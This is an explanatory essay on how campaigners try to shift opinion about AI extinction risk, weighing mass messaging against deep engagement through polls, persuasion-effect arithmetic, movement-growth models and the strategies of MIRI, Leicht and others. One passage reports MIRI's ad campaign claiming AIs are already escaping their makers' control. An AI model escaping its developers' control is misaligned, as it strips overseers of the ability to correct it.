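# Broad Reach or Deep Engagement: How Campaigners Try to Change Opinion on Technology Risk

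## The two strategies and how opinion change is measured

Campaigns about technology risk try to persuade the public, or the people with power over a technology, that it could do serious harm and that somebody should act before it does. Earlier campaigns concerned nuclear power, genetically modified crops and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since 2023 a growing number have concerned artificial intelligence (AI), and some of these warn of extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all people. Campaigners disagree about how to spend their limited money and time.

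Some campaigners favour broad reach, putting a short message before as many people as possible through news, film, advertising or online video. Others favour deep engagement, giving fewer people long, two-way or detailed contact with an argument through conversations, briefings, courses and books. Campaigners have to choose mainly because money and time are limited. An advertisement costs the same to make whether a thousand people see it or ten million, whereas each additional conversation takes up more of somebody's time. Books partly combine the two strategies, since a copy is cheap and can hold the whole argument, but most people who hear of a book never read it.

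### Whom to address and how much to tell them

Disputes about the two strategies often treat two separate choices as one. A campaign has to decide whether to address the public or elites, meaning people whose position gives them unusual influence over policy or the technology, such as lawmakers, officials, senior scientists and company leaders. It also has to decide whether to give that audience a slogan or the full case. Campaigns use all four combinations, not only slogans for the public and the full case for elites.

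| | Short message | Long or detailed contact |
|---|---|---|
| **The public** | A mass advertisement that millions of people see for thirty seconds | A citizens' jury, in which a few dozen residents picked by lot question experts for several days and then write recommendations |
| **Elites** | An open letter to company leaders | A private briefing for a lawmaker and staff |

A message aimed at one cell of the table can also reach another. Newspapers print open letters, for example, so a letter addressed to a handful of chief executives can reach millions of people. The table still helps show where people disagree. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the commentator Anton Leicht is wary of pitching extinction risk to the "lowest common denominator" when non-experts may lack the background to contribute. In Transformer's *Will AI safety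 become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, explains that she thinks many technical and policy specialists underestimate how well the public can follow a complex subject. If Rogers is right, her view supports citizens' juries and public courses much more than thirty-second advertisements, which leave out the complex part.

### What a campaign can change

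A campaign can try to change awareness (how much people know of an idea), attitude (which side they take on it) or salience (how important they think an issue is compared with others). It can also try to change what people do, such as voting, donating or writing to a representative, and finally policy. Campaigners sometimes plan as though each stage led to the next, but progress can stall for a different reason at each one. Someone who has heard of extinction risk may think it absurd, or may take it seriously but worry more about rent. A voter who does put AI first may find nobody to vote for. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% of American adults trust neither party to handle AI well, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The stages can also happen out of order, because officials can adopt a measure that hardly any voter has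 heard of.

The American dispute over data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on, shows how much attitude and salience can differ. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who opposed it strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Yet only 30% told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

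In the exit polls behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most important issue. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre. They had heard a lot about the issue, but their opposition did little to change their votes, which still went overwhelmingly to Republican candidates.

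### Measuring a change of opinion

Opinion moves for many reasons, so a change during a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign caused it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares two surveys by the Pew Research Center. In 2021, Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who felt more excited than concerned by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. AI campaigners were active in this period, but it also brought ChatGPT, fears about jobs and much news coverage that no campaigner arranged, and Pew changed the wording of its introduction to the question, so the trend doesn't show how much of the change campaigners caused.

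Researchers get round this problem with a randomised comparison. They recruit a sample and randomly assign some people to receive the message and the rest to receive nothing, or something unrelated. Random assignment should make the groups similar on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured. The researchers then ask everyone the same questions. The persuasion effect is the difference in opinion between the two groups.

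Suppose 2,000 adults take part in an experiment. Half watch a two-minute video about AI risk and half watch one about cookery. Afterwards, 46% of the first group and 40% of the second want the government to require safety tests. The measured effect is 6 percentage points, which could also be correctly reported as a 15% increase in support, since 6 is 15% of 40. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone can shift the difference by about four points either way, so the true effect is probably between two and ten points.

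Many studies use a scale instead of a yes-or-no question, and the scales differ. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. The result is the standardised effect, d. If the video group averages 54 on a 100-point scale, the cookery group averages 50 and the standard deviation is 25, then

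d = (54 − 50) / 25 = 0.16.

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Assuming answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.16 puts the average viewer of the AI video above about 56% of the cookery group, compared with 50% if the video had no effect. A weakness of d when comparing studies is that it depends on how widely answers vary as well as on the size of the shift. If the participants had agreed more to begin with, so that the standard deviation was 10, the same four-point shift would have given a d of 0.4.

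Most experiments take their last measurement of opinion minutes after the message. Suppose these researchers go back a month later and find 42% against 40%, so the effect has fallen from six points to two. This shrinking over time is called decay, and it is hard to study. Two measurements can't show whether the effect is heading to zero or has levelled off. Some participants will have dropped out, perhaps the least interested ones. A two-point effect is also too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. The researchers would need roughly 4,600 people in each group to bring the margin of error down to two points.

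A small effect can still matter if the message reaches enough people. If five million people saw the video and support stayed two points higher among them, the campaign would have gained 100,000 supporters. Long conversations that raised support by a lasting ten points among 2,000 people would have gained 200, which seems a poor result unless some of those people are lawmakers. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the video's advantage because people in an experiment sit through the whole message, while people at home often do not.

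### From closed circles to public campaigns

AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophe, mainly addressed elites for most of its history. Over about a decade, rich donors from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade leading institutions that the danger was real, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The money helped people into jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Transformer recounts that many in the field also favoured secrecy because they feared that public attention would set off a race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every area. That fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which carried the warning to a wide readership,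 also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT.

Two open letters from nonprofits brought the argument into the news in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The difference in content probably mattered more than the difference in length. A pause would have required a sacrifice from the companies, and no leading laboratory paused. Chief executives could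 sign the May statement far more easily because it made no demand.

*Big Picture AI Safety* collects interviews with 17 AI safety specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the field had made, they often mentioned insularity and a history of ignoring policy. But some thought extreme-sounding views had put people off, and some thought calling for a pause was unhelpful, so they did not agree on what the field should do instead. The sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations.

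MIRI later made one of the sharpest turns towards the public. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares toured to promote it. Also in 2025, a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike, one of them for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Other groups, including the British nonprofit ControlAI, began paying online video creators to cover the subject. By April 2026 the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the threat, had drawn 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, by Transformer's estimate. Watching a trailer takes much less effort than attending a protest on a Saturday, but the gap gives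 a rough sense of how many more people may be aware of an issue than act on it.

### Public concern in late 2026

The attitudes these campaigners want are already common in the United States. Roser compared five surveys that used random samples, and in every one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In June 2026, according to Pew, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were in between. In September, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

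Roser takes the 73% total to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists, which seems fair, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. The question also didn't ask people to compare this danger with others. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible worries about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

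Most people want AI development to slow down. In the Quinnipiac survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that the public would slow AI but not stop it. Labow reports that 64% think AI is developing too quickly and 8% think it is developing too slowly.

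The gap between the parties depends a good deal on the question. Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited in Pew's survey, but 22 points more likely to call development too fast in Labow's. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. Despite that title, it isn't clear that worry was still rising everywhere by then. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in Quinnipiac's March survey and 53% in September.

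Salience is much lower. EconoTimes reported that 35% of 1,119 adults surveyed in October 2026 counted AI among the most important issues for their vote in the midterm elections, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war. The 35% is a high estimate of AI's salience, because respondents could name as many issues as they liked. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also puts the economy, health care and Iran at the top of voters' priorities. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters picked the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten picked the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

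## The case for explaining the argument fully to fewer people

Campaigners who favour deep engagement worry about what people will take away from a short message, and about what lawmakers will do if an alarmed public demands action. Much of the theory behind this view comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others, including by preventing human extinction. Hardly anyone had heard of the movement in the mid-2010s, so its members could still choose how to introduce their ideas to the public. AI campaigners now have much less choice, so the theory only partly applies to them.

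### What a short message leaves out

Fidelity is how much of an idea's content and qualifications survives when somebody passes it on. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017), a post for the Centre for Effective Altruism, starts with the telephone game, in which players whisper a message along a line and usually end up with a very different one. If the players wrote the message down, bad handwriting would cause only a few errors, and if they forwarded it by email, the last player would receive an exact copy.

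In a newspaper interview, unlike in the game, readers receive the words intact, but the speaker or the reporter has already cut the argument to fit. To judge how much of an argument a method will lose, Vaughan looks at its breadth (how many ideas it has room for), depth (how much nuance it allows), environment (whether people are in a setting where they might change their minds) and feedback (whether the speaker can adjust the message after seeing how people take it). A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation in person does well on all of them. Many methods do well on only some, such as a book, which has breadth and depth but doesn't let its author see where a reader has gone wrong.

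Vaughan's main example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary than by working for a charity. The full argument has many qualifications. The best choice depends, for instance, on who would have taken the job otherwise and what skills and connections each career would build. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, set out the argument in a 15-page philosophy paper, and a colleague wrote a 100-page master's thesis on it. The headlines that followed included "Join Wall Street. Save the world." and "Forget your dreams. Earn to Give." Vaughan then heard people describe effective altruism as earning all the money you can and giving it to a few recommended charities.

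The people who gave those interviews knew that the press would simplify, and hoped the extra readers would make up for it. The Centre came to doubt that they would, and moved away from the mass media towards books, podcasts, conferences and local groups. It also tried to build up the academic standing of its ideas. Vaughan also suggests, less confidently, that repeated simplification could dilute an idea until it hardly differs from what people already think. The same could happen to "AI safety" if officials began using the phrase for any rule about chatbots.

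A handful of headlines and remarks is weak evidence. They show that distortion occurred, but not that it did net harm, because nobody counted the readers who saw a silly headline, looked further and liked what they found.

### The costs of avoiding the media

Five years later, a member of the movement writing as Arepo made this complaint in *Revisiting EA's media policy* (2022), arguing that the Centre had adopted its caution without data and without discussing what it gave up. A campaign may gain more from many people doing something a bit like what it wants than from a few doing almost exactly what it wants. Arepo's example is animal welfare, where activists turned the philosopher Peter Singer's argument about animal suffering into a rather different theory of animal rights, and others diluted his veganism into eating less meat. Arepo thinks both changes did animals a lot of good.

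That is also an impression rather than a measurement, and how well it applies elsewhere depends on the idea. Someone who half understands the advice to eat less meat will probably still follow it, but a garbled technical safety rule may protect nobody.

Silence can also leave critics to define an idea. A campaign can ask its supporters not to talk to journalists, but it can't ask its opponents, so a larger share of the coverage will come from them. Arepo recalls a reporter from The Economist who wanted to write about a hotel for effective altruists in Blackpool, an English seaside town. On a friend's advice, the hotel turned the reporter away at the door. The article duly noted that no resident was keen to talk, and ended with a neighbouring hotelier complaining about the noise. (The friend later explained that the advice came mostly from her own experience and not from the Centre's policy.)

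In the discussion under Arepo's post, the commenter Habryka defended the caution. Almost everyone Habryka knew who had given such an interview regretted it, because journalists had twisted their words and left them no way to object. Another commenter had gone on the radio and thought the coverage was fair. John Maxwell suggested, partly as a joke, that people should flip a coin to decide whether to accept each interview request, then compare the resulting articles. Without such a comparison, neither side can show what an interview changes, because a reporter who is refused one may write a worse article, the same article or none at all.

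People discuss technology risk on social media whether or not campaigners join in. The platforms reward short, provocative claims, but a short post can lead some readers to a long essay, and video sites carry interviews that last for hours. An organisation with its own account can at least correct a mistake where people are making it. The main drawback is that answering hostile replies takes researchers' time away from research. The fidelity model therefore gives campaigners a reason to prefer long formats and to make their short posts as faithful as they can, but not much reason to avoid social media altogether.

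### How early publicity can cost supporters later

A bad headline does lasting damage only if it changes how people respond when they later hear the full argument. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, models this by describing each person by their awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it, meaning how favourably they regard it, or would if they knew more. In this model, "publicity", such as a stunt that makes the news, raises awareness, while "advocacy" reaches fewer people but improves their inclination. Awareness can rise without inclination improving. Leach et al. (2025), in *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, found that outrage predicted how widely petitions spread but not how much support they won.

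Publicity can backfire. Suppose a campaign starts in a country of one million adults, all of whom will hear of it within ten years. It can begin with talks for 10,000 people or with a sensational advertisement that reaches 200,000. The advertisement annoys many viewers, who complain about the campaign to their friends, so people who hear of it later are less likely to join.

| | Start with talks | Start with the advertisement |
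|---|---|---|
| People reached in the first year | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of them who become supporters | 20% | 5% |
| Supporters after one year | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| People who hear of the campaign later | 990,000 | 800,000 |
| Share of them who become supporters | 8% | 4% |
| Supporters after ten years | 81,200 | 42,000 |

After a year the advertisement looks five times as successful. After ten years it has cost the campaign almost half its potential supporters.

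The result depends on four assumptions. The first is that the advertisement puts off people who never saw it. If 8% of the later group joined in both cases, the advertisement would bring in 74,000 supporters, much closer to the 81,200 from the talks. The second is that first impressions last. If the 190,000 viewers who didn't join also gave the campaign a second hearing, and 8% of them joined, the advertisement would finish ahead with 89,200. The third is that everybody eventually hears of the campaign, even after a quiet start. If only 400,000 more people heard of it after the talks, the total would be 34,000, fewer than the advertisement produced. The fourth is that there is no deadline. If parliament voted in the second year, the campaign would be much better off with 10,000 supporters than with 2,000.

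In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people gains ten a day and would eventually reach one million. A controversial opportunity would bring in 300 people at once, a month's growth, but put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. At the movement's current size that loss is 100 people, but at full size it is 10,000. Bringing growth forward by a month gives a month's extra work from the 990,000 people still to join, or 82,500 person-years. If the movement is short 10,000 people for twenty years after growth stops, it loses 200,000 person-years. The opportunity is therefore worth taking only if the damage lasts less than about eight years at full size.

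Whether publicity is a mistake depends on where the movement would end up without it. Cotton-Barratt expects publicity to work better where nearly everyone will come to agree, as happened with removing lead from consumer products, or where a project needs only a fixed amount of help. In those cases the movement's final size is settled, and publicity helps it reach that size sooner. Advocacy matters more where an issue will stay controversial, as abortion has, because the final balance of opinion is still open and small changes can have large effects. Suppose a movement attracts only people whose inclination is at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average. In a population of a billion, about 72,000 qualify. Lowering the threshold to 3.7 adds another 35,000.

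The model supports deep engagement less directly than its admirers sometimes suggest. Cotton-Barratt's example of advocacy is a persuasive opinion article in a newspaper, which is a form of broad reach. The model favours making an idea liked over merely making it known, so long conversations are the better choice only if they make people like the idea more. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* says that inclination seems harder to change than awareness. The Centre therefore decided to concentrate on raising awareness among people who were already well disposed, which is a reason to choose the audience carefully whatever the length of the message.

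Cotton-Barratt also assumes that a movement grows mainly through its own members, and notes that growing it today could have much less effect if outside events, such as the uptake of a new technology, drive the growth. AI is such a case. Most people have now formed an impression of AI from products, news and employers, so campaigners can't give them their first one, though they may still be able to shape first impressions of the extinction argument. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought that a shortage of credible research limited attention to extinction risks, so good research might do more for the cause than promotion.

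### Leicht's argument against building a movement

Cotton-Barratt suggests that a small, very favourable group with no opponents may influence policy more than a larger group with loud opponents. Leicht argued much more fully against seeking mass support in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, shortly before MIRI's book appeared. Leicht urged donors and policy organisations to keep well away from attempts to build a popular movement for AI safety.

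The argument starts from Leicht's view that most people who want AI regulated are not chiefly worried about losing control of it. A movement large enough to matter would therefore have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies, and make very simple claims. Its members would then commit themselves to particular demands, because they would judge their progress by whether they were winning them. Useful AI policy changes too quickly for fixed demands. Leicht points out that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level of ability, or around rules for any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. A few specialists can change their proposals when the technology changes, but a movement that tries to do so may split.

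Leicht compares this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, arguing that it united people with very different grievances behind one demand and could not move those people to another cause afterwards. But Nigel Farage, a leading figure in that campaign, has since gathered many of the same voters in a new party, Reform UK, with demands about immigration. This weakens the example, because movements evidently can change their demands, though not necessarily for the better.

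Campaigners also cannot see whether extinction risk is falling. In road safety, they can track the number of deaths as they move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, which keeps them focused on their goal. Some apparent victories on extinction risk could even increase it, for instance if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally. Leicht expects a movement without a clear measure of success to drift towards whatever its largest groups care about most. Lawmakers could then satisfy the movement with popular measures against technology companies, even if those measures did little to reduce catastrophic risk.

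Leicht also fears for the support that AI safety already has. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so partly because the public opposition looked genuine. If AI safety donors had organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturfing, an organised campaign posing as spontaneous public feeling. Opponents would also blame the specialists who brief officials for whatever protesters said or did.

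Instead of one broad movement, Leicht recommends many narrow groups, each speaking for a real constituency on an issue its members care about. The model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against sexual abuse images of children. Other groups could represent workers on employment or artists on copyright. Their narrow aims would make them harder to capture, and because nobody would see them mainly as AI safety groups, a misstep by one of them would do less harm to the specialists. However, none of these constituencies has extinction risk as its own issue, so it isn't clear which would press for measures against it.

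A test case came in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, predicted that people worried about extinction would be among the weakest members of any coalition large enough to pass such a law. In Leicht's view, a halt in the United States alone would send computers, money and talent to other countries, so a useful pause needs an enforceable international treaty. The coalition's other members would have little reason to wait for one, especially with an election coming. The bill does restrict exports of advanced chips, but Leicht objects that this wouldn't stop other countries from pooling the chips they already have or building new supply chains.

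*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the online forum LessWrong, argues that an anti-AI movement is forming anyway and that people worried about extinction should join it and steer it. It also predicts that American security officials would resist any pause that bound only their own country. Leicht answered that the movement would form either way, but that safety campaigners would have enough influence over it to damage their own position and too little to steer it as precisely as they need to. The two sides disagree partly because they judge the risk itself differently. Someone who thinks the present course probably ends in extinction will welcome almost any delay. Leicht thinks AI development has gone better than anyone could reasonably have hoped, so he sees much more to lose from a clumsy halt.

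### Leaving extinction risk to specialists

Another LessWrong post, *Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, argues more generally that experts and officials should handle extinction risk without much public involvement. Its author fears that a public debate would divide people into camps for and against safety, perhaps along party lines, and make it harder to work with whichever party ended up opposed. The post also argues that most people care little about risks that seem remote and strange, and that lobbying officials is quicker than changing the minds of a whole population, an advantage if dangerous AI may arrive soon. In the worked example, a deadline favoured publicity over slower persuasion of the public, but a campaign that can reach the right officials directly may not need the advertisement either.

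The post cites biological weapons and asteroid impacts as precedents, since officials have worked on both without popular demand. These are encouraging, but no rich industry opposed the work on asteroids. By contrast, investors and executives from the AI industry backed a network of political committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, Transformer reports. The post also cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as a policy that owed little to voters. President Trump's administration later rescinded it, which suggests that policies officials adopt without much public attention can be dropped the same way by their successors.

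The author concedes, among other things, that climate activism has arguably succeeded despite being mainly about a future risk, and that AI had already become politicised without much help from safety campaigners. Events have since strengthened both points. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that most Americans now want AI to slow down, while the Trump administration has rejected calls for this. It is harder to tell whether the fear of division is justified. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects in several countries. The messages shifted policy preferences in the expected directions, but they also reduced political engagement and support for extreme petitions. They concerned jobs and automation, so people may react differently to warnings of extinction.

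By April 2026 Leicht had accepted that some AI issues would become prominent whatever specialists did. *Seductive Salience* argues that public attention helps more with blocking laws than with writing them. Opponents of the moratorium on state laws only had to agree that they disliked it, and they had little in common once the question became what to do instead. Leicht would therefore keep policies that need precision, such as safety rules for the most advanced models, out of the public eye for as long as possible. On issues that are bound to become prominent, such as jobs, Leicht would have specialists prepare workable proposals before politicians go looking for them. This may be sound advice, but there could be little time to follow it. *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, April 2026) described AI as rising in salience faster than any other issue among American voters.

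Keeping an issue quiet also keeps voters out of it, at least for a time, and Leicht admits to being troubled by that. Leicht answers that elected representatives are entitled to try to work out a policy during their term, after which the public can judge the results. Most technical policy is made that way. This answer is less comfortable for people who believe that AI could kill everyone, because they can't count on voters having a later chance to correct a mistake.

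## The case for reaching the public

Leicht would keep technical AI policy out of the public eye so that specialists have room to shape it. Campaigners who favour broad reach reply that companies also benefit when voters aren't watching, and that they have far more money than the specialists. Some add that people have a right to hear about the danger, whether or not telling them helps to pass a law.

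### Industry money and public attention

Most people never find out how their representative voted on a technical bill. Those who do usually have money or jobs at stake, and they can reward or punish the lawmaker. When the public pays little attention to an issue, organised interests therefore tend to get their way, even when most voters would prefer the opposite.

Suppose a lawmaker with 100,000 voters has to decide whether to back a rule requiring safety tests for AI, which 80% of them support. If she backs it, an industry group will run advertisements that lose her 2,000 votes. If one voter in a hundred on each side would change their vote because of the rule, backing it gains her 800 votes and loses her 200, which doesn't make up for the advertisements. Raising support to 90% would barely help, since she would gain 900 and lose 100. But if support stayed at 80% and five voters in a hundred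 on each side cared enough to switch, she would gain 4,000 and lose 1,000, more than enough to make up for the advertisements.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Wiblin thinks the American government could stop a race to superintelligence with little difficulty if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and the machines they need come from a handful of factories.

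*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real powers, while 15% think there is enough regulation now. It describes a similar gap between public opinion and policy in the United States, where the federal government has been removing barriers for the industry.

The industry is also spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, its network of political committees, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, who lost a June 2026 Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth advocacy group that Leicht admires, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks backfired. He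 says Bores was polling in single digits before they began, and credits the backlash with bringing him within a few thousand votes of winning.

If Calvin is right, the industry paid to make its own issue more prominent. However, Encode campaigns for AI regulation, and candidates often rise from single digits in the polls as an election approaches. Another candidate, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored New York's AI safety bill, so Bores wasn't the only choice for voters who wanted regulation.

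Wiblin's argument also requires AI to become one of the country's top two or three priorities, which would be very hard for campaigners to achieve because it is still far behind the economy and the cost of living. Wiblin expects future AI incidents to make people care more. Warnings could have some effect before then, because politicians particularly fear being blamed for a disaster after ignoring a warning. That is a reason to put the warning on record now, but it doesn't answer Leicht's point that public attention is more useful for blocking laws than for writing them.

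### Risks that nobody agreed to

The right-to-know argument applies even if a campaign doesn't change policy. A surgeon has to explain the dangers of an operation even to a patient who is almost certain to go ahead. If AI caused human extinction, it would also kill people who had never used an AI product, so nobody can opt out of the risk. No company can ask everyone on Earth for permission, so the nearest substitute is for people to decide through their governments, which they can do only if they know about the risk.

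PauseAI, an activist group that wants a worldwide halt to developing the most advanced models, would put the burden of proof on AI companies by requiring them to show that their systems are safe before building them. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, also appeals to fairness. He told Transformer that people already feel AI companies are reshaping society without anyone's consent.

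In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. It lists seven things AI companies have signed everyone up for, including safety promises that the companies keep breaking and AIs that are already escaping their makers' control. MIRI's chief executive complained that "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it", according to the LessWrong post *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026).

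The same post criticises the campaign's film for never explaining what superintelligence is or why it would threaten anyone. Some viewers may not realise what the film is about, since President Trump has started calling AI in general "super intelligence". Another user replied that the film was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

That may be enough to make people angry, but a right to know is surely a right to an accurate account, including how far experts disagree. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. The right-to-know argument therefore gives campaigners a reason to address everybody, but also to tell them much more than a short film can. Campaigners can satisfy the salience argument much more easily with a slogan.

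### MIRI's turn to the public

Many campaigners for broad reach also say that persuading elites has been tried without success. Transformer argues that the AI safety field has relied on a few well-connected experts to get the industry regulated behind closed doors, and that this isn't working. It quotes Daniel Filan, one of the specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, who suggested by analogy that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

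Whether elite persuasion failed depends on its goal, because elites have been willing to acknowledge the danger but much less willing to accept binding limits. Company leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In September 2026, six American AI companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced work. Elites' reluctance to accept binding limits doesn't mean that the public would be better at imposing them.

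MIRI is the best-known organisation to turn to public campaigning, but it gave up mainly on technical research. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such systems safe. By the end of 2020, Soares was writing that MIRI's latest research programme had largely failed.

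*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) explains why the organisation then turned to policy and communication. GPT-4 was more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, so there seemed to be less time for research to succeed. The public and policymakers were also more receptive to the warnings than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week, and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that broad public communication and policy change were now its top priority.

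MIRI's 2024 communications strategy was aimed mainly at policymakers, but MIRI also wanted to reach the public because elected politicians want to please their constituents. It chose to be blunt, against the advice of people who told it to save up credibility and avoid seeming strange. Other groups were already giving watered-down versions of the message, and MIRI thought that ordinary political bargaining would leave any law too weak to prevent extinction.

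MIRI expected people to move between short and long formats. Someone might hear of MIRI on a talk show, go to its website or a book for the full argument, and then follow it on social media for regular reminders. In 2024 MIRI decided not to invest in protests, which it didn't think it would be good at, but by March 2026 Soares was speaking at one.

One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote to Bourgon's update, arguing that the organisation was better at research and should aim its arguments at regulators, scientific advisers and decision-makers in AI companies. The dissenter did not expect substantial regulatory success within one to three years. Nearly three years later, no government or leading company has agreed to the halt that MIRI wants.

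Donors have nevertheless given MIRI more money for the new strategy. At the end of 2025, MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach. Its fundraiser brought in $3.4 million. It then received $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

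### Finding allies with more familiar worries

Leicht fears that a broad movement would drop extinction risk in favour of its members' other concerns. The public already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so Transformer suggests that campaigners on the issue may have little to lose, and may need to join other causes to get it on the agenda at all. The article describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at work and a data centre behind the local school. He doesn't know what his teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and another child wants to leave college and work in construction. They could all want AI companies brought under control without having heard of superintelligence.

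Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, sees such worries as symptoms of an underlying problem, which is that a small group of investors and executives is gathering enormous power with nothing to restrain it. That problem also worries people who fear extinction. He thinks the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with groups that have power of their own. From his experience of organising, he expects the people most affected by AI to fight hardest. Transformer adds that a movement would give angry people a better alternative to violence such as the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home.

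Several groups have begun building this coalition. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, alongside PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. The campaign group Ekō is collecting public signatures for it. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) tells visitors that billionaires are using them as test subjects, and also mentions children, surveillance and energy bills. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes a similar effort, a daily news service that covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content in the hope that readers will then take more interest in long-term risks.

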